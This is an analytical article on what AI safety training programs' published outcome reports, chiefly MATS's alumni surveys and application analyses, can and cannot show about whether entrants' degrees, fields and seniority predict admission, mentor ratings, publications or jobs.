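# What the outcome reports of AI safety training programs show about entrants' backgrounds

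## The programs, and two different questions about background

AI safety training programs are courses, fellowships and residencies that prepare people for work on reducing the risks of advanced AI systems. The shortest take a week and the longest run for more than a year. Many organizers publish outcome reports, such as alumni surveys, job counts or lists of papers. Someone deciding whether to apply would want to know whether a PhD, a degree in a particular field or ten years of work made success more likely. But organizers mostly report who took part, which doesn't show whether people with those backgrounds were more likely to succeed.

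### What the programs teach and whom they admit

Reading courses require the least of entrants. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Participants read, write and join expert-led video discussions in groups of about eight. The course covers the main lines of research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do). BlueDot recruits researchers, engineers and people early in their careers, and considers a two-hour primer enough technical background. The course's longer 2023 forerunner had eight weeks of reading followed by four weeks of project work, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*.

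Skills courses teach people to write the code that safety research needs. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) runs full time in London for four weeks, after an optional week of fundamentals. Participants spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations, then a week on a project. The staff select applicants who program well and seem likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general. About 370 people applied for ARENA 7.0, which ran in January and February 2026, and 29 attended, including four whom the staff had met in earlier application rounds.

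The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches part of ARENA's material over 14 Saturdays, for people who cannot leave a job or a degree. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, the program first ran in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. The organizers chose 21 of 46 applicants from written applications alone, and 19 finished. By 2026 TARA was recruiting across the Asia-Pacific region.

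In mentored research programs, entrants do research from the start. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) gives each fellow an experienced mentor and 12 weeks of full-time work in Berkeley or London, which may be extended by 6 or 12 months. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, anyone aged 18 or over may apply, whatever their background. But in its advice to applicants, MATS (2026) describes an ideal candidate as having technical research experience, "generally at a postgraduate level", or a background in policy. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers.

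AI Safety Camp is looser. Participants work online in teams for three months, each team on a project that its leader proposed. The leader of a research project needs some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier safety program, must give at least 10 hours a week, and picks the rest of the team. London has two more fellowships of the same general type. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks. According to *Inside Pivotal*, by Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact, Pivotal funds nine weeks of research on technical safety or governance.

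A residency, such as the one Anthropic runs, places entrants in a laboratory that may later hire them. According to an unofficial summary, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, Anthropic's residency lasts four months and requires good Python but no PhD, and over 40% of the first cohort went on to full-time jobs at the company. A residency's placement figure therefore depends in good part on the host's hiring decisions.

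People also move from one program to the next. MATS wants applicants to know the field about as well as someone who has finished a BlueDot course, and TARA's organizers see their Saturday program as preparation for programs like MATS. One program can therefore count admission to another as an outcome, as TARA did when it listed a participant's offer from a research program among its career results.

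### What the organizers count

Most of the programs' headline results are about jobs. MATS reported in August 2026 that 75% of the alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining "impactful". AI Safety Camp credits itself with 43 jobs and 10 new organizations, but gives these as totals rather than as a share of participants. These are all claims about placement, meaning that a person is in a job, degree or funded project that the organizers count as AI safety work. Each program's organizers decide what counts, so placement rates are hard to compare across programs.

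It also matters whether outcomes are self-reported, meaning alumni answered a survey, or traced, meaning somebody looked the alumni up. Alumni for whom a program went well have more reason to answer its survey, so the replies may not be typical. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, uses both methods. The researchers got 24 survey replies, a response rate of about 10%, and then looked up the careers of 101 participants because they did not trust the replies to be typical.

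The reports also count publications differently. In MATS's 2024 survey of its early alumni, the most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Arb Research used a stricter test for its main estimate. It counted only people who had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, and it excluded the camp project and any follow-on work. A PhD student who wrote one forum post after the program would therefore count as published in the MATS survey, but Arb would exclude her if she already had two old papers on AI, regardless of how much she wrote later.

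Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, because participants can be surveyed before they leave. ARENA 7.0 scored 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment, and TARA's first cohort rated their willingness to recommend the program at 9.43. TARA listed figures like these first among its results when it advertised a later round. They are useful to people running a course but have little bearing on background and careers, because a participant can enjoy five weeks in London and then return to their old job.

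Programs also ask alumni what they think the program changed, which requires them to guess what they would have done without it. ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed about 9.4 weeks to learn the material alone. TARA's participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum unaided at 41.8% on average. Among MATS's respondents, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, though "possibly" could mean a wide range of likelihoods. These answers could vary by background. For example, a PhD student who already had a supervisor and a desk might have published anyway, while a software engineer might not have. Checking this would require splitting the answers by background.

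### Composition and success rate

Suppose a program has 100 alumni, of whom 20 hold PhDs and 50 now work in AI safety. These figures can't show whether having a PhD helped, because they fit all of the following cases.

| Invented case | PhD holders placed | Others placed | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | Neither |
| B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | PhD holders |
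| C | 4 of 20 (20%) | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | Everyone else |

MATS reports that 20% of its 2024 survey respondents held a PhD. This figure describes composition, the share of alumni who have a given background. The percentages in the table are success rates by background, the share of people with a given background who reached the outcome. Only success rates can show that background predicts success. Calculating the rate for PhDs requires knowing how many people with PhDs entered and how many of them succeeded, and most reports leave out both numbers.

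The same problem arises one step earlier, at admission, because a cohort's makeup doesn't show how likely applicants from each background were to get in. For example, a program might admit 100 of 400 applicants, 20 of them with PhDs. If 200 of the applicants had PhDs, then PhD holders had a 10% chance of getting in and everyone else had a 40% chance. If only 20 applicants had PhDs, all of them got in.

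Composition also depends heavily on the rules of entry. AI Safety Camp accepts a year of doctoral study as proof that someone can lead a research project, so the expected presence of doctoral students among its leaders is not evidence that they lead better. ARENA makes composition part of its definition of success. The first of its four criteria is to "source high-quality participants", and its evidence for the 2026 run includes seven people who held or were pursuing technical doctorates and seven with over a year of professional software engineering. An entrant with a PhD improves the result on that criterion just by enrolling. The criterion is sensible for an admissions team to track, but it doesn't show whether doctorates lead to safety careers.

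### Three meanings of "successful"

Even a proper success rate needs an outcome, and the word "successful" covers at least three.

One measure of success is admission to a program. MATS has the most data on this measure because it has records on thousands of applicants, but admission mostly reflects the selectors' preferences. If they prefer applicants with PhDs, having a PhD will predict admission, whether or not PhD holders do better research.

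Success can also mean doing well during the program. MATS asks mentors to score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and averages the four scores. This measures the work more directly, but it is still one person's opinion of someone they met a few months earlier.

Success can also mean that, after the program, a fellow gets a job in the field or publishes. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts a fellow as successful if a tracker of alumni papers lists at least one publication by them. Differences in time to publish complicate this measure, since the oldest cohort had about two years and the newest about six months.

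A background that helps an applicant get into a program may not help them do well there. MATS's analysts test the two separately. They found that, among types of reference, those from AI safety organizations best predicted whether a mentor's team would rank an applicant for a place. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines whether the same references are also associated with good ratings later. In medicine, where the same difficulty arises, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied MD-PhD programs, which train doctors who also do research. They found that the measures available on applicants did not predict how long students took to finish or whether they dropped out.

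### AUC, R² and rank correlation

Three statistics recur wherever someone has tested prediction properly.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Say three fellows who later published had application scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two who did not publish had 6 and 3. There are six ways to pair a fellow who published with one who did not. The fellow who published had the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

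R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for in the sample. Suppose mentors rate two fellows with bachelor's degrees 4 and 6, and two with master's degrees 8 and 10. The overall average is 7, and the squared distances from it add up to 20. If we predict each rating from the average for that degree, 5 or 9, the squared distances from the predictions add up to 4. Degree accounts for 16 of the 20, so R² is 0.8.

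With four people, luck could easily produce that. R² has another weakness in small samples. Adding a predictor to an ordinary regression never lowers it, even if the predictor is useless. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports R² values of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 for three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The analysts had fewer predictors for the first cohort, so some of the later increase may come from having more predictors rather than better information.

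Rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a person's two ranks and n is the number of people. If a selection committee ranks five fellows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their mentors rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

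In the overview of its selection data that MATS (2026) compiled in May, scores on CodeSignal, a timed coding test, predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 (0.5 would mean no relation), but their rank correlation with mentor evaluations was about zero. People who did well on the test were more likely to get in but, once in, no more likely to impress their mentors. Some of that gap may be range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only people who already scored high are observed. Still, anyone who used admission as the measure of success would have called the coding test a good predictor.

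### Degree, field and seniority

"Background" combines three things that often don't match: level of education, seniority and field. For example, a 35-year-old software engineer with a bachelor's degree has more seniority but less education than a 24-year-old mathematician in the first year of a doctorate, and the two come from different fields.

Organizers record degree most often, usually as the highest level a person has reached, but the details vary. MATS asked its alumni for their highest academic degree. ARENA groups people who hold a doctorate with those still working towards one, so a first-year doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher count alike. For its applicants, MATS uses four levels (no college, bachelor's, master's, doctoral) and, in most cohorts, separately records whether the person is currently enrolled. Its analysts then turn the levels into a single ordered scale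 for their regressions. If they enter that scale as a plain number, the model assigns the same effect to the step from bachelor's to master's as to the step from master's to doctorate, and it could miss a pattern in which only the doctorate matters.

Missing answers can distort the results more than the coding does. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the doctoral share of applicants rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then drops to 8% in summer 2026. But the four education levels add up to only 75% for that last cohort, compared with nearly 100% in earlier ones, so a quarter of its applicants have no level in the table. The commentary describes a modest decline in doctorates, which matches neither the earlier rise nor the sudden drop.

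The reports describe entrants' fields much less precisely. TARA's organizers say their first cohort ranged from software engineers to students and academic machine learning researchers, but give no counts. ARENA gives counts, but its list mixes occupations with stages of study. It includes seven software engineers, six students, seven current or recent doctoral students, three AI safety researchers and one data scientist. Doctoral students in physics and computer science would therefore fall into the same category. The list also adds up to 30 for a cohort of 29, so either one person is listed twice or the count is wrong.

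Years of relevant work would be the natural measure of seniority, but hardly any program publishes it. ARENA's nearest figure is that seven of the 29 people in its cohort had at least a year of software engineering experience. Its staff also write that mid-career software engineers made up "a large proportion" of the cohort, but seven is about a quarter, and one year is not mid-career. Elsewhere they use "academic seniority" to mean that the cohort had fewer undergraduates than the one before, which is still a measure of degree. MATS's regressions on ratings and publications include the coding test, the education scale, counts of background items marked familiar, applied or expert, and, for later cohorts, reviewers' scores. They don't include field of study or years of work, so they can test degree directly but can test the other two only as far as the reviewers' scores and skill counts reflect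 them.

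## What MATS alumni surveys report

MATS has surveyed its alumni several times about their careers, and most of those who replied were working on AI safety. But the published results don't compare people with different degrees, fields or amounts of experience.

### The 2024 survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and published the results that September. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of those asked, which implies about 157 alumni.

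The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40%, and a PhD for 20%, or about 14 people. Only finished degrees count, so a fourth-year doctoral student would appear under bachelor's or master's. MATS doesn't say whether these are the degrees people had when they joined or when they replied, so the 20% could include people from the first cohort who finished a doctorate after joining.

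Nearly half of respondents (49%) were working or interning on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or control (limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two groups to get its headline figure of 78%. It also reports that 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, including LessWrong posts (45%).

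The 78% is broader than an employment rate because it includes interns and independent researchers, who may be living on short grants or savings. About 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Even if all 39 gave details, that is 25 people, or about a third of respondents. Others may have found work without a formal interview, for instance with their mentors, but the results don't give a total for people in paid jobs.

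These totals don't show what share of PhDs were in alignment work. Of the 72 respondents, 56 were in alignment work and 16 weren't. If all 14 PhDs were among the 16, then 0% of PhDs and 97% of the others were in alignment work. If all 14 were among the 56, the figures would be 100% and 72%.

Backgrounds and outcomes appear together only in comments from individual alumni, whose experiences varied. One doctoral student was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. Another told MATS that leaving for the program had slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor. A former machine learning engineer thought they would "plausibly" have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. These comments suggest that the program's downsides vary from person to person, but they don't show who was more likely to succeed.

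When the survey asked alumni how the program had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% named research or technical skills and 38% named "legible career capital", meaning credentials that employers recognize. Such credentials might help people without a doctorate more than people who already have one. MATS could have checked this by splitting the answers by degree.

### What the missing replies could change

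About 85 of the 157 alumni didn't reply. If none of them was in alignment work, the rate for all alumni was 36% (56 of 157). If all of them were, it was 90% (141 of 157). The same calculation works for the other outcomes.

| Outcome in the 2024 survey | Respondents | Lowest possible rate for all alumni | Highest possible rate for all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment work | 78% | 36% | 90% |
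| Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |

The true rates are unlikely to be at either end of the range. If alumni who had left the field were less likely to respond, the true rates were probably somewhat lower than those among respondents.

Missing replies would also limit a comparison between degrees, even if MATS published one. If PhDs replied at the same 46% rate as everyone else, there would be about 30 PhDs and 126 others among all alumni. In the result most favorable to the PhDs, all 14 who replied would be in alignment work, compared with 42 of the other 58. Depending on what the people who didn't reply were doing, the rate among all alumni could then be anywhere from 47% to 100% for PhDs and from 33% to 87% for everyone else. Because these ranges overlap, even that result wouldn't prove that PhDs did better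 unless we also assumed that the missing alumni in the two groups were roughly alike.

With so few respondents, one or two people can also change a percentage substantially. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), then corrected this to 1.4%, which is one person. The original list had five names, but two had not finished the program by the cutoff date and two others had replied too late for the main analysis. Including the two late replies would have made the figure 4.1%. In a group of 14 PhDs, each person accounts for about seven percentage points.

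### The winter 2023–24 cohort and its extension

Of the 63 fellows in the fifth cohort, 10% had a PhD, and 28% either had one or were studying for one. Another 30% had or were studying for a master's, 38% had at most a bachelor's or were still in college, and 3% had no college education. Among the 2024 respondents, 20% had a PhD. The fifth cohort's 10% is the closer comparison because both figures count only finished degrees. Using the 28%, which includes doctoral students, would make the fifth cohort's share look higher than the 2024 share instead of half as large.

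At the start of the program, MATS asked these fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without it. Eight said they would have done alignment research with a mentor anyway. Seven of the eight were students, compared with about half of the whole cohort. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the suggestion that students, who often already have a supervisor, depend less on the program than software engineers do.

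Many fellows stay on to finish their research. Fifty members of this cohort applied for an extension that ran from April to July 2024, and 36 were accepted based on their mentors' endorsements, outside funding and a research plan. About five months after the extension ended, MATS followed up with 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. The outcomes of the other 18 are unknown, so the share of all 36 who were working full time on safety could be from 31% to 81%.

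Three of the 18 people in this follow-up had no job, which is a lot for a group that had already passed two rounds of selection. MATS called this "a partial failure" of the help it gives people as they leave. Its staff blamed thin backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised program into industry, and gaps in technical skill or research experience. The last explanation suggests that seniority mattered, but the staff don't say how many of the three it applied to.

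In a survey of 16 fellows near the end of the extension, at least 60% were concerned about whether they were ready for technical jobs. They said they needed research experience to be credible and that leading AI companies ask for three to five years of engineering experience. Between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location. A comparison of outcomes by degree would have to account for these constraints, because a highly qualified researcher who can't get a visa may be put in the same category as one whom no employer wanted.

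The definition of employment also makes people from some backgrounds more likely to count as employed. MATS counted any paid position, including one at a university. Four of the 18 were pursuing a PhD. A funded doctoral student who returns to their university after the program counts as employed without applying for a job, while an engineer who quit a job to take part has to find another. If doctoral students were unemployed less often, the definition alone could explain it.

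Results by destination look similar. Two people whose first choice was academia went on to enter or continue a PhD. But MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models) and then did. One person did join such a company, in a technical role outside safety. Mentors had been more hopeful halfway through the main program, when they judged that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could probably get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. The follow-up came about ten months later, but hiring takes time, and the 18 may not be typical of the 56.

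Two other results from the extension are unclear. In its summary, MATS writes that 75% of fellows published their results in some form and that 57% *of those* had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the group. Later, it writes that 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. It also reports 6% of people (one of 18) at technical safety organizations in one place and about 17% (three of 18) at "established orgs" in another. Both could be true if the larger figure includes employers outside safety.

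### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed alumni of all its cohorts in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. The analysts had application data only for cohorts 4.0 and later, so they kept the 106 respondents whose most recent cohort was in that range. In the table, numbers ending in .1 are extensions, so 5.1 is the extension of cohort 5.0. Each person appears only under the latest stage they took part in.

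| Latest cohort | Respondents | Any publication | Top conference paper | AI safety organization | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 67% | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 36% | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
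| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 13% | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% |

Of the 106 people, 101 (95%) were at an AI safety organization and 86 (81%) were at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must be in both columns. Some overlap makes sense, since a person on a lab's safety team could reasonably select both. But all 18 people in the 8.1 row are counted at a frontier lab, and they had only recently started their extension. In its advertisement for the next cohort, MATS wrote that 75 of the 98 fellows in its latest program were continuing for another six months. Perhaps respondents who were still in the program gave their mentor's employer as their own. Whatever the reason, we can't treat the frontier-lab column as a placement rate, and the same problem may have inflated the safety column for the newest cohorts.

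The analysts' comments don't match their table. They write that "50–80%+" of respondents in each cohort work at a safety nonprofit or company, but the lowest figure in the safety column is 83%. They also write that professional connections and a stronger resume dominate the list of benefits, but more MATS respondents named better research or technical skills (32) than a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) or a mentor's reference (21). Grouping the last three answers gives 75 mentions, which supports the analysts' point, but skills were still the most common single answer, as they were in 2024.

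MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, which raises every rate. The analysts counted blank answers as "no", which lowers the rates. A fellow who published a paper but skipped the question, for example, counts as unpublished. If people early in their careers skipped more questions than people with long publication lists, this rule alone would make seniority look like an advantage.

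Among respondents from cohorts 8.0 and 8.1, 36% had published something, compared with 77% of those from earlier cohorts. Most of that gap is probably due to the time it takes to write and publish research. A fair test of whether a particular degree helps people publish would therefore compare people from the same cohort. Otherwise, whichever degree was more common in the early cohorts would appear to help.

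MATS asks applicants about their education, so its analysts could match degrees to these outcomes. This would hardly be worth doing for employment, because only five of the 106 respondents weren't at a safety organization. If 20 of the 106 had PhDs and having one made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of those five had a PhD, which would give PhD holders a 100% success rate. Publication would be a better outcome to test, because about a third of respondents hadn't published. MATS has tested whether degree is related to publication using a tracked list of publications, but not using the publications in this survey.

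The response rate is also unclear. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the end of 2025. If it sent the survey to nearly all of them, about 28% replied. In that case, even if the excluded respondents resembled the other 106, the share of all alumni at safety organizations could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all, depending on where the alumni who didn't reply work.

### MATS's job figures for all alumni

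Looking up what each alumnus went on to do would avoid most of these problems. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni had gone to work at AI companies, MATS replied that it was researching where all its alumni had ended up. It said the survey was incomplete but the information was usually public, and promised to share the results separately. Since then it has published figures for alumni in general rather than survey respondents. These may come from that research, but MATS doesn't explain how it got them in the advertisements and interview where they appear.

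In 2025, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. When it advertised its summer 2026 program, MATS gave "about 80%" for alumni in general, but in a mailing-list notice for the same program, it again gave 80% for those who had graduated before 2025.

Ryan Kidd, then co-executive director of MATS and now its CEO, used the broader version in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that 80% of the 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and about 98% were employed in some capacity. He added that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants, which most people wouldn't call a permanent job.

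The cutoff makes a large difference to the number of people involved. Eighty percent of 446 is about 357. If the 446 include the 98 fellows from the summer 2025 cohort, at most 348 people had graduated before 2025, and 80% of that is at most 278. So the two versions differ by at least 79 people, most of whom would have been only a few months out of the program or still in its extension. In August 2026, MATS reported a slightly lower figure, 75%, for everyone who had graduated before that year. This could mean that newer graduates were finding it harder to get safety jobs, or only that they had had less time to look.

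If roughly 80% of all the earlier alumni were in the field, the 2024 survey's figure of 78% among respondents probably wasn't badly inflated by non-response. The comparison is loose, because the later figure covers more cohorts, was collected later and includes security work. It also doesn't rule out that people with certain degrees were more likely to reply than others.

### Research experience and the PhD

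Kidd made the most direct claim about background in the same interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said that people who enter MATS with research experience "do so much better on average" than those with less, and that staying in academia through a PhD was therefore a good option for many. He has seen more fellows than almost anyone, so his impression is some evidence, but he gave no figures and didn't say whether "better" meant getting a job, publishing or impressing a mentor. He most likely meant getting a job, since he was explaining why people struggle to get hired.

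People can also have research experience without a doctorate. Kidd said that about 15% of fellows had a PhD and that 20% had no bachelor's degree, including undergraduates and some people who had never enrolled in one. Kidd, who has a PhD in physics, has written that he doesn't think a PhD is necessary for AI safety research. This is consistent with his other claim, since a PhD can help without being necessary.

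He told The Cognitive Revolution that fast-growing safety teams struggle to find people who can soon manage others or lead research, so seniority could matter in a different way. That need would favor someone with ten years in industry over a new graduate, whatever their degrees. But he thought younger people had an advantage with the newest AI tools. The survey results don't include years of work experience, so they can't show which effect is larger.

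Even if experienced fellows had a clear advantage, that would not show how much the program had contributed. Kidd says MATS aims more to speed up promising researchers than to win over people who would otherwise have done something else. He says that many applicants, including some whom MATS turns down, are already skilled researchers or engineers, and that some have worked on AI safety before. Fellows like these might well have entered the field anyway. He also says that fellows with earlier safety experience generally thought MATS was much better than their alternatives, or that it was critical for finding collaborators or co-founders. To find out whether the program helped experienced fellows more than it helped newcomers, MATS would need to compare both groups with similar applicants who didn't get in.

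## Whether MATS application records predicted ratings and publications

MATS's application records allow a more direct test than its surveys do, because they link applicants' answers to how they did later. An analysis of these records for cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, dated 10 May 2026, is on a public website. Its 31 short write-ups are meant to help MATS design its selection process for autumn 2026. They are unsigned and use internal data, and nothing suggests that anyone outside MATS reviewed them. The notes to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's AI coding assistant, so an AI system probably did some of the calculating or writing.

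The commentary often disagrees with the tables. According to the commentary in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features explain under 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the table gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. Where the two conflict, the tables are safer to rely on because they are closer to the data, though they have problems too. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, the table lists 57 and 67 fellows, while MATS's summary page, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, lists 37 and 58 for the same analysis.

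### Who got in

Mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted, so the selection process affects every later result. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied to cohort 10.0, the first with a fully central review. Of these, 804 reached the last stage, where mentors' teams reviewed them. The teams ranked 189 for a place, and 126 received offers.

MATS used a language model's grades of the applications to decide who reached the last stage. For people applying to do empirical research (experiments, as opposed to theory or policy), it combined the grades into a composite score from 0 to 4. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%.

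MATS designed this score to depend on an applicant's field. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted to join, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with top grades in everything would score 4.0 with directly relevant experience and 3.2 with distant experience. Mentors' teams ranked 28.7% of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, but only 8.4% of those in the next fifth. If physicists or biologists were less likely to get in, the formula may be part of the reason.

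The effect of degrees on admission is harder to work out. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives this breakdown of applicants:

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

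Applicants became more educated between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, contrary to the commentary. In cohort 10.0, between 8% and 33% of applicants had doctorates, depending on how many of those missing from the table had one, so the apparent collapse in the doctoral share may not have happened.

These figures don't show whether applicants with PhDs were more or less likely to get in, because MATS doesn't explain whether "doctoral" includes applicants who were still studying for a doctorate. MATS's CEO has said that about 15% of fellows had a PhD. If about a quarter of applicants had one, PhD holders were only about half as likely to get in as everyone else. But in the fifth cohort, 10% of fellows had a PhD and 28% either had one or were working towards one, so if "doctoral" includes students, doctoral applicants could have been more likely to get in than others.

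MATS could easily settle this with data it already has. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports admission rates by gender. In cohort 9.0, for example, 45 of 484 male applicants (9.3%) and 21 of 205 female applicants (10.2%) were admitted. MATS also has education levels for the same applicants, but it breaks down admission rates only by gender and race.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether experience in AI safety predicted which applicants got ranked. In cohort 10.0, years of involvement in the field had an AUC of 0.60, and the number of kinds of involvement had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants gave a usable number of years. Scores on a question that asked applicants to put the risks from AI in order were a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.65. Applicants scored well if their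 order resembled the one MATS had in mind, so the question measured agreement with the program's priorities more than seniority.

People who had applied to MATS before did much better than first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors' teams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS writes that the gap "narrows substantially" at that stage and that the teams didn't see the two groups very differently. The ratio did fall, from 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grew from 9 to 11 percentage points. The two groups' average composite scores at that stage were nearly equal (2.51 and 2.44), so returning applicants must have had something that the score didn't measure. They may have had more research experience by then,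 or known more people in the field. People whose first application went badly may also have been less likely to try again, in which case reapplying wouldn't raise a typical applicant's chances by nearly as much.

### The coding test

Applicants to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 took the same timed coding test, run by the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines whether the scores predicted admission and whether they predicted mentor evaluations.

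| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with ratings | ρ with mentor evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

Reviewers saw the scores, so it isn't surprising that applicants with high scores were more likely to get in. MATS also entered a score of 0 for applicants it marked as having cheated. It probably rejected them, which would have raised the AUC without showing anything about coding ability. Only cohort 9.0 has actual records of offers, so the analysts had to use a proxy for admission in the other two.

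Among admitted fellows, higher coding scores did not go with better ratings. MATS gives no margins of error for these correlations, but with about 70 fellows per cohort, each margin is roughly ±0.24. The average correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05. This is fairly good evidence that coding scores had at most a slight positive relationship with ratings in this group.

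Each rating is an average of four scores. The coding test correlates negatively with commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), and with AI safety knowledge in cohort 8.0 (−0.33). MATS's commentary calls the correlations with the separate scores "small and inconsistent", which understates this pattern. Perhaps strong programmers could get in without much background in AI safety, while weaker programmers had to be more committed.

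These results don't show that engineers do worse than academics, because MATS doesn't break down the scores or ratings by occupation. They also concern only one kind of programming skill, and someone who is good at building large systems may not be especially fast at short exercises.

### Range restriction

MATS can't see how rejected applicants would have performed. If nearly everyone it admits has a high coding score, there is little variation left to relate to ratings. If the correlation among all applicants is r, then the correlation among admitted people is

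r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among admitted people divided by the spread among all applicants. For example, suppose that the coding test had a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and that scores were half as spread out among fellows. Then r′ = 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28. A useful test would look mediocre.

This effect probably doesn't explain the result for the coding test. Under the formula, the correlation shrinks but stays positive. Even if we take the top of the combined interval, 0.05, and assume selection halved the spread, the correlation among all applicants would have been only about 0.10.

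But the formula assumes that selectors choose people by test score alone. In practice, they let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which can make the two negatively correlated among the people admitted. Suppose a program scores applicants from 1 to 5 on both coding and research, every combination is equally common, and the program admits anyone with a total of at least 8. The two scores are unrelated among all applicants. The program admits the combinations 3 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 5 and 5. Among the people admitted, the correlation is −0.5, because anyone weak in one area had to be strong in the other. If mentors mainly cared about research, they would give better coders lower ratings on average, even though coding didn't harm anyone's research.

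The same problem affects degrees. Ordinary range restriction would be mild, because MATS admits people at every level of education. If doctorates made up 28% of applicants and 15% of fellows, u would be about 0.8, and a correlation of 0.5 would fall only to about 0.42. Compensation is a bigger concern. A fellow with a bachelor's degree who got in ahead of hundreds of people with doctorates probably had some other strength, such as an impressive project, so a PhD could look useless among fellows even if PhD holders would do better on average in the whole applicant pool.

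The measured accuracy of MATS's own composite score depends heavily on which applicants are compared. MATS reports an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which empirical applicants the mentors' teams would rank, but 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The lower figure is subject to range restriction. The higher one is inflated because MATS used the score to decide who reached that stage, and people who didn't reach it had almost no chance of being ranked.

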